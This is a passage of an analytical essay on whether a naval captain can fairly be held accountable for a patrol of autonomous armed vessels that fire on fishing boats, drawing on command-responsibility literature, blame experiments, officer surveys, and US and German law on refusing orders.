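Navies already hold captains accountable for the actions of people they could not control at the time. The *Fitzgerald*'s captain, for example, was held accountable for mistakes his watch officers made while he was asleep. Pyle wants the same rule for machines. Pyle's position in effect denies premise 1 for commanders, since their job includes answering for events they did not control.

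Michelson, an American army officer, made a similar case in The Strategy Bridge in 2017. He describes an attack helicopter with artificial intelligence that mistakenly fires on a place full of civilians and kills or wounds dozens. He writes that this is roughly what happened in October 2015, when a crewed American gunship struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The services investigated such disasters long before autonomous weapons existed. Their investigators can distinguish a leader's bad decision from an equipment failure or an institutional failure, and they sometimes exonerate the commander. Michelson would extend these investigations to machines and have commanders set how freely each machine may fire.

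This is a good argument that a service can find out what happened, but a weaker one for blaming the commander, because an investigation that can clear a commander may do so whenever the software was at fault.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus objects to the comparison. In a passage that Pyle quotes, he argues that command responsibility cannot close the gap because it governs dealings between people, and machines are not part of "relationships of authority and obedience". The objection is moral as well as legal. A lieutenant can weigh an order and reject it, and so can share the blame with the captain, whereas a vessel only receives settings. If the navy treats the vessel as a subordinate, the captain also bears the blame that a lieutenant would have shared.

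Leveringhaus's objection does not excuse the captain on the chosen patrol. If the vessels are not subordinates, they are equipment, and people are responsible for how they use equipment. On the imposed patrol, this reasoning again suggests that the admiral is responsible, because the admiral decided to use the vessels. Pyle partly agrees, accepting that a commander may be less responsible for a machine that a superior imposed against advice.

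Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. He argues that children are too independent for their commanders to fully control them but too young to be fully responsible, so nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. Many people would instead blame the adult who armed the children, and more harshly than they would blame an officer who led adults. By that reasoning, someone who deploys an agent that cannot be held responsible for its actions takes on more responsibility. The comparison is imperfect because some of the blame is for the wrong done to the children.

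### Penalties as incentives

Another defence of holding the captain liable does not depend on blame. Its supporters can accept that nobody is blameworthy, and reply to premise 5 that a just war needs somebody who will be held liable for each wrongful death, whether or not that person was at fault. People who expect to be held liable will be more careful.

Some evidence suggests that commanders need the incentive. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) report a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could shed guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. They conclude that machines may give people a stronger reason to delegate morally sensitive decisions. An automatic penalty would remove some of the advantage of delegating to a machine.

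A penalty for each wrong shot would work on the chosen patrol, but crudely. The captain could reduce the risk of being penalized equally well by moving to the quieter waters or by staying in the strait with the stricter threshold, which lets more missile boats through. An officer who is penalized for dead fishermen but not for sunk convoys has no reason to prefer the better option. A captain who fears the penalty also has a reason not to read the logs closely.

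On the imposed patrol, the captain can still inspect the vessels but can change little else, so penalizing the captain does almost nothing for safety. Penalizing the admiral or the engineers would do more good. Even where a penalty makes people careful, that does not show that the person penalized deserves it. Someone might accept a fine or a change of post solely because it makes people careful, but reject that justification for prison or a public finding that the captain had failed.

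### Responsibility accepted in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that it is unfair to simply assign the blame to a commanding officer. They propose that someone of high rank should volunteer for it. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a general or a president would publicly agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machines do. This would be a condition of holding the office, accepted in exchange for its prestige. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, though the person blamed has consented to it. That person would also get the credit when the machines behaved well.

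The proposal contradicts premise 1 because it lets consent connect people to harm they neither caused nor controlled. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons. They would like someone to ask serving officers whether they would sign, and they think widespread refusal might be enough to stop development.

One of their examples is a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers below as part of the job. But such an agreement creates only liability. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay the bank if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor has not defaulted. Similarly, an officer who signs the blank check becomes liable for a wrong shot without having done anything wrong. An officer who signed without asking how often the software fails would deserve blame, but for making a careless decision, not for having agreed to accept blame.

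Champagne and Tonkens insist that consent also be informed and free. The captain of the chosen patrol knows the error rate and wants the vessels, so it seems fair to hold that captain liable. Under their terms, the captain of the imposed patrol is not liable, having been forced to accept the agreement, and whoever applied the force arguably is. They also suggest letting officers formally record that they are unwilling. The US Navy's rule of "absolute" responsibility makes no such exception. An officer accepts it on taking command, possibly months before anyone mentions autonomous vessels, and it is doubtful that this general promise amounts to informed consent to a machine that arrives later.

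Whether the blame is fair also depends on the commander's rank. Champagne and Tonkens want somebody near the top to sign for the responsibility, but lieutenants now command the American divisions of unmanned vessels. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* ends with a military ethics teacher's complaint about this kind of mismatch. Defence consultants run battle simulations that influence which weapons the services buy, and the simulations the teacher saw contained no civilians. The consultants take almost no responsibility for the result, while a new lieutenant "feels the full brunt of accountability".

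### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that blame often went to a person who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

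Nobody is aboard the 12 vessels, so the nearest human is the captain ashore. The term describes the captain of the imposed patrol well. If the navy relieves that officer and changes nothing else, the other 11 vessels and any others with the same software will still have the fault. The term fits the captain of the chosen patrol poorly, because that captain made the decisions that mattered most. So blame is not necessarily misplaced just because it falls on the nearest human.

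The officer may suffer more than a damaged career. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that when a military pairs good people badly with AI, they can detach themselves from responsibility for their decisions. They may also suffer *moral injury*, lasting distress over having taken part in something they believe was wrong. The paper recommends that militaries track these effects with methods from workplace health and safety. A captain who gave a warning, lost the argument and then learned of the deaths seems particularly at risk.

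*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology itself. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, also rejects the idea that such gaps are inevitable, and warns that responsibility may be misplaced. Blaming the institution is convincing for the imposed patrol, where a navy chose to separate the decisions from the officer who answers for them. It is less convincing for the ferry. A navy can always avoid an unforeseeable accident by keeping its vessels in port, but by that standard every accident is an institutional choice.

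### How people assign blame

The public, which can put pressure on a navy after a disaster, may judge responsibility differently from philosophers. Kneer and Christen tested versions of Sparrow's story on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI that could make its own decisions in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on separate seven-point scales.

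The experiment therefore measured blame of a commander separately from blame of whoever flew the aircraft. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of replacing the human pilot with an AI | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's responsibility falls by | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General's responsibility rises by | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

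If the ratings follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of those who read about an AI pilot blamed the general more than the average reader of the version with a human pilot did. American and German participants clearly held the general responsible only when the pilot was an AI, while Japanese participants did so in both cases. The average rating for the pilot and general together hardly changed. Participants also assigned the AI considerable moral responsibility, which undermines Sparrow's claim that people are typically reluctant to blame a machine.

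Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system, but they found the opposite for the general. The general did get less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but that is a different comparison.

By contrast, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found that people blamed a drone's military operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. Its three survey experiments, on a representative sample of the American public, varied how much the human and the machine each controlled and asked about mistakes that killed civilians. Together with Kneer and Christen's result, this suggests that blame moves from the operator partly to the machine and partly to whoever sent it. The captain, who has no operator below and resembles the general, would then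 attract more blame. But the two studies used different scenarios, and the general's pilot committed a deliberate crime while the vessel made a mistake.

Feier and colleagues found that people who delegated to a machine escaped guilt more easily than people who delegated to a human, which seems to conflict with the result above. The stakes and setting differed, so both results may be right. Kneer and Christen did not vary whether the general had chosen the AI or had it forced on him, the comparison that matters most for the captain.

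Research on cars suggests that adding a human supervisor can reduce how much people blame the machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people gave a fully autonomous car a mean blame rating of 75.56. When a human shared control and both failed to prevent the accident, the machine's rating was 48.51. When only one of them erred, people blamed the machine about as much as the human for the same mistake (49.78 and 53.36). An officer watching the vessels over a poor link might therefore draw blame away from the software while preventing few of its mistakes.

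People also judge humans and machines by different standards. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that might stop a terrorist attack but kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

This suggests why a navy might relieve a captain who had no control, though it doesn't show whom people *ought* to blame. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Kneer and Christen set out to test, uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want to punish somebody for a harm even though nobody deserves it. He fears that they will punish the wrong person, or that those with something to hide will encourage them to do so.

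### What survives the loss of control

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" for several things at once. Matthias himself gives the word two meanings. A responsible person should be able to explain his or her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is someone whom others may rightly resent or praise. His gap affects the second meaning much more than the first. For the captain, it helps to separate four things:

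| | What it depends on | Chosen patrol | Imposed patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Control and foresight | The captain, for careless choices before launch | The admiral; the captain only for careless checks |
| Liability to a penalty | Informed consent, or a useful incentive | Fair for the captain, within limits | Fair for the admiral, hardly for the captain |
| Duty to answer | Having held the command | The captain, in full | The captain and the admiral, in full |
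| Duty to repair | Being able to put something right | The captain and the navy | The captain, the admiral and the navy |

Losing control weakens every part of a commander's responsibility except the duty to answer for what happened. The captain knows what the order said, which tests existed, who chose the threshold and what advice the admiral received, and the fishermen's families are entitled to hear it. Giving that account is different from admitting guilt. The journalist Vermont Royster, in a 1969 column that Pyle quotes, wrote that the sea's tradition of accounting "can absolve as well as condemn". But a hearing cannot absolve a captain whom the navy has already decided to dismiss.

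The captain still has part of the duty to repair, because that duty requires some power to act. During the silence the captain can do nothing for the crew of the fishing boat. Afterwards the captain can preserve the logs, keep the vessels in port and warn other officers who use the same software. But if the navy relieves the captain on the day the vessels return, the officer who knows most about the patrol loses the authority to do most of this and can only answer questions. Compensation is the state's responsibility. As Matthias notes, societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

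## Why might an officer refuse such a command, and may they?

So far the captain has always accepted the command, but an officer who sees the terms beforehand might want to refuse it. One obvious reason is that the imposed patrol is unfair, since the captain would answer for shots that only other people could have prevented. A wrong shot could also end the captain's career.

Other reasons concern the fishermen more than the captain. An officer may doubt that the software can tell local fishing boats from missile boats, or may believe that no machine should choose whom to kill, however accurate it is. A better test record would remove the doubt but not the moral objection.

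An officer may also object to having had no part in training or approving the vessels' software. The same officer might gladly command the vessels after six months of trials in home waters.

### The career risk in numbers

Suppose each vessel has a 0.2% chance of making a serious error on any given day, such as firing on a fishing boat. Twelve vessels over 30 days make 360 vessel-days, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.998³⁶⁰, or about 51%. The risk rises quickly if the captain has to run several patrols:

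| Chance of a serious error per vessel-day | One patrol | Three patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 51% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 66% |

At these invented rates, the risk on a single patrol falls between the 18% for quieter waters and the 86% for the busy strait in the earlier example. If the navy relieved the captain after any serious error, the higher rate would give the captain about an even chance of losing command within a month.

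The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but vessels with the same software may fail together. In the extreme case, a fault would affect all 12 vessels on the same day or none of them. The average number of errors would stay the same, but the chance of any error during a patrol would fall to about 6%, and a patrol with any error would have at least 12 errors. This would make the captain's career safer but the worst outcome far worse.

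A commander of people could lower the error rate during the month. With 12 crewed boats reporting in, the captain might spend the first ten days learning which lieutenants were unreliable, then replace the weakest and warn the rest about a near miss. If that halved the error rate for the remaining 20 days, the chance of a serious error over the month would fall from 51% to 38%. The captain of a silent patrol cannot do this, and on the imposed patrol the captain could not lower the rate before launch either.

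Even so, an officer who cares only about promotion might accept, because turning down a command can also hurt a career. If a career without any further command is worth 1 and being relieved is worth 0, then at a 51% risk of relief, accepting is the better choice when a successful command is worth more than about 2.1. At a 30% risk, the threshold falls to 1.4. Many ambitious officers would probably value a successful command at least that highly, so the career risk better explains why officers would be reluctant than why they would refuse.

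### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in the technology each time on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust.

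The descriptions varied nine attributes at random: the platform, the purpose, the precision, the degree of autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers' lives saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, lets a researcher estimate how much each attribute matters while the others also change. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reported a sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings, and called it a convenience sample that did not represent the US military.

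The table shows some of the effects on trust, after Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
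| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |

One step on the original scale equals 0.25, so full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a step, while the highest death toll lowered it by more than a whole step. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by a further 0.12. The platform and the other countries using the technology made little difference. Officers who favoured approval by Congress trusted AI more, by 0.14, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when accidents happen.

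Average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. That average includes systems that only relayed messages or gathered intelligence, so it probably overstates trust in armed ones.

These surveys measured officers' trust, but nobody asked the officers whether they would take command of such a system or answer for its mistakes. An officer who distrusts a weapon may still obey an order to use it. None of the platforms was a ship. The 2026 paper presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using in a war, so their answers seem to be at least as much evidence about weapons.

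One officer did connect trust with accountability, and wanted precision "above 95 percent" for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". If that means more than 95% of shots must hit proper targets, the patrol would fail at its original setting, where about 83% of shots would do so. It would pass at the stricter threshold, where about 97% would, but it would let three missile boats through on average.

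Younger people may be less wary. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in American university officer-training programmes. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. Lieutenants now command American divisions of unmanned vessels, so the officers the Navy picks for these posts may be more like the cadets than like the war-college sample.

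Officers elsewhere also want a human involved. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. It found strong support for using AI in demanding military tasks as long as a human supervises the AI, which nobody can do on a silent patrol.

### Declining a command, or asking to leave it

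An officer who wants no part in the patrol can do four different things, with very different consequences under American rules:

| Act | Legal position | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a command before appointment | Permitted on request | Usually no later command |
| Asking to be relieved | No offence, but the duty to obey continues until a superior agrees | Probably no later command |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Lawful, and a duty if the order is clearly illegal | A trial, if the service thinks the order was lawful |
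| Refusing a lawful order | A crime | Up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime |

The U.S. Navy's *Procedures for Officers Not Desiring Orders to Command or Executive Officer* (2020) call declining a command "a professional decision made by the officer concerned". An officer selected by a board must apply by letter to the personnel command, which makes the final decision. The letter goes into the officer's permanent record. The Navy says the decision limits only assignments to command, so the officer can still serve in other posts. An officer who would rather retire must first complete any service still owed.

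The Army was stricter in 2015. Army Times' *Command lists to be released Feb. 5* (2015) reported that officers who declined a post after the Army published the specific assignments would lose their eligibility. For medical officers, the ban covered command at every grade, according to Army Times' *Medical officer command, key assignments announced* (2015). Officers could instead request a deferment, which a senior general had to approve.

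Under such a rule, an officer has to volunteer for command before learning which command they will get. Someone who hoped for a destroyer but was given 12 unmanned vessels could turn them down only by also giving up the chance to command a destroyer.

Staying out of the competition for command is easier. Beynon's *More than Half of Senior Army Officers Are Turning Down Command Consideration* reports that 54% of eligible Army officers opted out of the assessment for battalion command in 2024, compared with an average of 40% since 2019. An Army spokesperson said the main reasons were personal and family circumstances, such as being able to retire, so the figures are not evidence of doubts about AI. But an officer with such doubts could also opt out, and the engineers would never hear about those doubts.

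The Navy's procedure covers officers who have not yet taken command. A captain already in charge of the vessels can ask the admiral for relief, but remains responsible for the whole command until a competent authority grants it. If the admiral refuses, the captain still has to launch, and the admiral now knows the captain is reluctant.

### Refusing an unlawful order

American officers have to obey only lawful orders, but they disobey at their own risk. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, as reproduced in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. That inference does not apply to a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, normally long after the officer has had to choose whether to obey.

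The Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse orders that clearly violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. They need not check every order for doubtful points, and may presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. The duty to refuse is weaker for someone not competent to judge whether the order violates the law of war.

According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, military law does not define an unlawful order and sets no criminal penalty simply for failing to disobey one. However, an officer who carries out an obviously criminal order can't use obedience as a defence.

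An order to add life rafts to the vessels' list of targets would be clearly illegal, and the captain would have to refuse it. An order to launch vessels that misidentify one fishing boat in 1,000 as a target probably would not be, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. If the rate were one in 200, about half the shots would hit fishing boats, and the captain would have a serious argument that the attack was indiscriminate. But the captain might be relying on test results that only an engineer could properly interpret, and few officers would want to risk prison by refusing an order over a disputed error rate.

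The approval papers may provide a better argument for refusing. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a general order is unlawful if it conflicts with lawful superior orders or exceeds the issuer's authority. The same rule presumably applies to an admiral's order to one captain. An order to use the vessels in waters their approval doesn't cover might breach the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and so be unlawful. But someone more senior may have authorised the new waters without telling the captain.

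### Refusing a lawful order

The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is five years' confinement, or death in time of war. If the captain obeys but carelessly neglects some duty, and a fisherman dies as a result, the maximum for that dereliction is 18 months. Prosecutors might add other charges, and courts seldom impose the maximum, but based on these figures, an officer considering only the legal risk would launch.

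Under the Orders Project's text of the manual, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. An officer's sincere belief that an order is unlawful does not make it unlawful. The soldier Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia on his Army uniform, and a court-martial sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. His case reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, but the order's lawfulness remained a question for the judge, not the panel that convicted him.

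American law excuses only those conscientious objectors who object to all war. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two men who thought the Vietnam War unjust. Guy Gillette had failed to report when drafted, and Louis Negre, already a soldier, had asked for a discharge after receiving orders for Vietnam. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 1300.06* (2007) applied the same rule to serving members, excluding anyone who wants to choose which war to fight in. *Conscientious Objection in the US Military* (2026) confirms that courts have consistently rejected selective objection.

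An objection to autonomous weapons is narrower still, because the officer may be willing to fight the same war with a crewed ship. An officer who opposed all war could qualify, but is unlikely to be a candidate for command.

### Major Pfaff and the German exception

German law gives soldiers more freedom to refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and the leading case concerns military software. In April 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on a computer project for the German armed forces. According to The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey*, his superiors could not guarantee that American forces would not use the program. Pfaff thought the war was illegal and did not want to support it, even indirectly.

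A military court demoted Pfaff to captain. He appealed, and so did the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, relying on the German constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience.

Schultz explains in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that the judges asked whether the facts showed that Pfaff's decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, without asking whether it was correct. They set out grave doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's support for it, but Schultz reads this as part of deciding whether Pfaff's conscience had really been at stake, not as a binding ruling on the war.

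The defence ministry read the judgment narrowly. It sent its legal advisers and instructors an internal paper on such cases, as the government confirmed in a reply to opposition members of parliament, printed in the Bundestag's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006). The members had quoted a passage telling soldiers with legal doubts about a military policy to follow their employer's view of the law. The government replied that the members had taken the passage out of context and that the paper went on to discuss conscience in detail. *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, a critical account by the civil-rights group Humanistische Union, quotes the ministry's argument that professional soldiers voluntarily accept tighter limits as a risk of their occupation.

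A German captain ordered to launch the 12 vessels could cite Pfaff's case, and would be more closely connected to the harm than Pfaff was. Pfaff feared that his program might indirectly help a war, while the captain would be sending out the weapons that fired. But the captain would have to object on grounds of conscience. A belief that nobody may let a machine choose whom to kill could meet the court's test, but a fear of being relieved or a judgment that the error rate was twice what it should be probably could not.

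### The argument for obeying

Whether a refusal is legal does not settle whether it is wise or justified. An article in War on the Rocks separates three reasons people give for disobeying an order: that it would defeat the mission, that it is immoral, and that it would harm the political order or the national interest. An officer who refuses the patrol because he or she believes autonomous weapons are bad policy is giving the third reason, which faces the strongest objection. Elected leaders and the officials under them decide which weapons a country uses, and letting an officer veto that decision would weaken civilian control.

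The objection is weaker if the officer refuses because these particular vessels are not ready, since the officials may not know that. However, readiness depends partly on how many wrong shots are acceptable, and under American policy senior officials decide that. A captain who discovers that nobody tested the vessels on local fishing boats has a fact to report, but one who knows that the officials saw the test results and accepted them is only disagreeing with their decision.

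Refusing can also hurt other people. If the vessels stay in port, either the convoys sail unprotected or crewed ships take over and their sailors face the missile boats, while the officer who refused may be safe in a staff job.

If an officer refuses, the post may also go to somebody less careful. Suppose a careful captain would check the vessels thoroughly before launch, cutting the chance of a serious error from 51% to 30%, and the replacement would not. Refusing then makes the fishermen safer only if it has more than a 41% chance of stopping the patrol. On the imposed patrol, however, the captain can change very little, so a careless replacement does little extra harm, and even a small chance of stopping the launch is a reason to refuse. The argument about the replacement is therefore weakest for officers who can do little to reduce the risk, and they have the most reason to refuse.

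### Refusing to get under way

Mission command has always left some room for disobedience. In *When Not to Obey Orders*, Milburn (2019) retells a story from the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 in which a Prussian major defended himself by saying he had only followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles reportedly answered that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey. Milburn thinks an officer's oath and duty to subordinates may sometimes require disobeying even a legal order.

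An essay on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog applies this to two commanders who took unready vessels to sea. One was the captain of the *Fitzgerald*. The other led two Navy boats that Iran captured near Farsi Island in January 2016 (the essay mistakenly says 2014) after hasty engine repairs failed and left them drifting. Both crews were exhausted and undertrained. A maintenance note on one of the *Fitzgerald*'s radars read "Problem known since 2012. Declared hopeless." Both commanders had asked their superiors for help but not received enough.

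The essay accepts that obedience must be the default and that these orders were lawful. But it argues that both commanders could reasonably have refused to leave port, because a commander must not hazard the vessel needlessly or expose the crew to unjustified danger. Only they could compare the vessel's condition that morning with the task ahead and refuse on the crew's behalf.

The obligation to the crew does not apply to unmanned vessels, and few people would defy an admiral to save one. The captain of the 12 vessels would have to refuse for the sake of fishermen outside the captain's command. The captain also has less special knowledge than the *Fitzgerald*'s captain had, because the engineers understand the software better. But the captain may know the strait better than they do, and a refusal based on how the local boats look at night would deserve more attention than one based on general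 unease.

A refusal is a strong signal because the officer risks so much by refusing. Before the 2017 collisions, the Navy had received many warnings that were less risky to give. Defense News' *The Pacific Fleet has drawn a red line* (2019) describes how Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin's staff at the 7th Fleet repeatedly warned superiors about ships that were behind on maintenance and training, and routinely recommended against giving them tasks. The ships sailed anyway, 17 sailors died, and the Navy fired Aucoin. In 2019 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told lawmakers that unready ships were no longer getting under way, according to Navy Times' *PACFLEET commander says this happens when a ship isn't ready to deploy* (2019).

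The U.S. Naval Institute essay uses the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience to set limits on refusal. The officer should first have tried the normal channels in good faith, and refusals must stay rare because several at once could cripple the fleet. The essay also describes a dilemma for the Navy. If the Navy left the officer unpunished, it would admit that the ship was unready and might encourage others to refuse, but punishing the officer would contradict its claim that it picks commanders for their judgement.

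Military law also gives officers a reason to refuse alone. People who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful authority, commit mutiny, which can be punished by death. A group of captains who agreed not to launch would send a clearer message than one captain, but they would take a far greater risk.

In 2017, more than 100 Navy instructor pilots refused to fly the T-45, a crewed training jet, because they believed its oxygen system was making pilots ill (Tomlinson, 2017, *Navy Instructor Pilots Refusing to Fly Over Safety Concerns*). The Navy acknowledged that 40% of instructors had refused their flights on one Friday, but one instructor put the figure closer to 75%. At one meeting, a pilot showed engineers photographs of a faulty system and said the photographs had been sent to their headquarters. The engineers replied that they had never received them.

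The head of naval aviation, Vice Admiral Mike Shoemaker, said nobody was telling the pilots to "Fly or else". On 5 April he grounded the jets for three days. According to USNI News' *Temporary Fix Identified for T-45C Trainer* (2017), the pause lasted 12 days, and the jets then returned to limited flying, with no carrier landings or high-altitude missions until engineers found a permanent solution.

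The pilots succeeded partly because their commanders let them decide, so they had no order to disobey. There were also many of them, they had felt the symptoms themselves, and they were risking their own lives in peacetime. The captain of the 12 vessels would be a single officer, safe ashore, with a test report and a wartime order to launch.

### Accepting under protest

An officer with doubts can also take the command and object to its terms. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2020), the usual procedure for an order of doubtful legality is to consult the legal staff and ask the superior to clarify it. The officer has time to do this if the launch is some way off. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, saying that one will disobey a future order does not itself count as disobeying it, so a captain who tells the admiral in May that the vessels should not sail in June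 has not disobeyed the order.

A useful objection is specific. If the captain's letter states that the software has never encountered the wooden trawlers in this strait, the admiral can check this. The captain can also propose remedies, such as a week of trials, a smaller area, five-day patrols, or requiring vessels to break silence before firing. If the admiral refuses, the letter becomes evidence for any later inquiry.

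The letter may also help a prosecutor, so the captain must be able to show what he or she did about the danger it describes. An officer who writes a warning but skips the prescribed tests would be in a worse position than one who never noticed the problem.

Under mission command, if the admiral's order leaves the method open, the captain may tighten the firing threshold or keep the vessels away from the fishing grounds without asking anyone. But a captain who makes obedience conditional, saying "I will launch only if you lift the silence," refuses a lawful order by keeping the vessels in port after the admiral insists on the silence.

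The captain might also refuse dishonestly, by accepting the order and then quietly setting the vessels so cautiously that they will hardly ever fire. The fishermen would be safer, but the admiral would send convoys through the strait believing they were protected. An open refusal at least lets the admiral make other plans.

An officer can also lose command for protesting. In April 2020 the Navy relieved Captain Brett Crozier of the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* after his letter pleading for help with a coronavirus outbreak on board reached the press. Crozier had not refused any order. Unless a navy gives its commanders a formal right to reject a system, an admiral can disregard a captain's written objection and order the system's launch.

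## How could accountability be matched to control?

A navy could match accountability to control in two ways. It could give the captain more control over the 12 vessels through limits on their use, directives written in advance, orders checked by software, and a legal standard of control. Or it could make the captain answer for less by letting commanders reject a system, making other officials answer for their own decisions, and having the state pay for accidents that are nobody's fault.

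Much depends on whether the captain made the main choices, as on the chosen patrol, or advised against them, as on the imposed one.

### Limits on area, time and targets

A commander who cannot steer an autonomous weapon can still limit which people and vehicles it encounters. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander in this example keeps it on stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, behind roadblocks that keep civilians out. Nearer the towns, the commander adds no-fire areas around hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts.

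The captain could likewise put a no-fire area over the main fishing grounds. In the earlier example, the patrol met 2,000 fishing boats and could expect two wrong shots. If three-quarters of those boats stay on the grounds, the no-fire area leaves 500 at risk. The expected number of wrong shots falls to 0.5, and the chance of at least one falls from 86% to 39%. The captain could also narrow the list of targets, for instance to boats whose missile-guidance radar is switched on.

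The enemy can exploit such limits. Once missile boats learn of the no-fire area, they will head for it, putting warships among the fishermen. Miller's answer is to have autonomous weapons watch the roads, which frees helicopters to work in the towns, where human pilots can better tell enemies from civilians. A navy could post a crewed boat on the fishing grounds for the same reason. This would require some of the crew the autonomous vessels were meant to save, but far fewer than a crewed patrol of the whole strait.

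The admiral sets the limits for the imposed patrol. Better limits would protect the fishermen, but they would not give the captain any more control.

### Advance control directives

In a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which a commander authorises what a machine will do during a period when nobody can reach it. This is a military equivalent of the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient wants or refuses for a time when the patient can no longer decide.

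The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They run the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in an instant and speeding up a long undersea patrol. For each scenario the commander decides what the machine should do and what should trigger it. The finished document covers:

- what the machine can do, and in which terrain and weather
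- the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for, and which the commander does
- what records the machine must keep.

At sea, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios, acts within the directive, and hands over its records when contact resumes.

This would have made the captain consider a question that the patrol order left out. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat should reveal its position to help. If the captain had worked through that case before launch, he or she would have had to decide whether a vessel may break silence to report people in the water. The directive might not have prevented the shot at the fishing boat, but it might have saved some of the crew.

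Devitt concedes there is plenty of evidence that care directives in medicine make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness takes turns that nobody discussed. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be held to a few functions that people can plan for, and will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting the functions does help, but a vessel that cannot deviate will carry out a directive that plainly no longer fits, whereas a doctor can question it. Directives are therefore better suited to short missions in empty waters than to month-long missions among trawlers.

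The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to his or her own body, while the captain accepts risks on behalf of fishermen. Devitt acknowledges that commanders face little physical danger but points out that they risk moral injury and legal responsibility.

### Orders that software can check

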